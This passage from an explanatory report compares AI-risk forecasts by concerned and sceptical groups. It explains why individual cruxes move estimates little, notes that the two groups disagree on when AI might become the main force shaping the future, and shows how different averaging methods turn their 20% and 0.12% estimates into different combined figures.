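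The effect is small partly because people already allow for both answers. The institute gives the example of a sceptic who puts the risk at 1% and the chance of a "yes" to some question at 20%. A "yes" would raise the risk estimate to 3.4% and a "no" would lower it to 0.4%. The average of these two figures, weighted by their chances, must equal 1%, or the sceptic should change the estimate today. Several cruxes together might have a larger effect, but nobody knows how far their answers overlap, so their effects can't simply be added up.

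Near-term economic effects and many of the usual measures of AI progress were weak cruxes. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important areas by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Someone could correctly predict every benchmark score and revenue figure until 2030 without giving either group much reason to adopt that person's view of 2100.

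Even with agreed weights for each group, the combined forecast would depend on the method of averaging. The two groups' final estimates were 20% and 0.12%. With equal weights, the plain average is about 10%, while averaging the logarithms of the odds gives 1.7%. If the sceptics received 90% of the weight, the two methods would give 2.1% and 0.2%.
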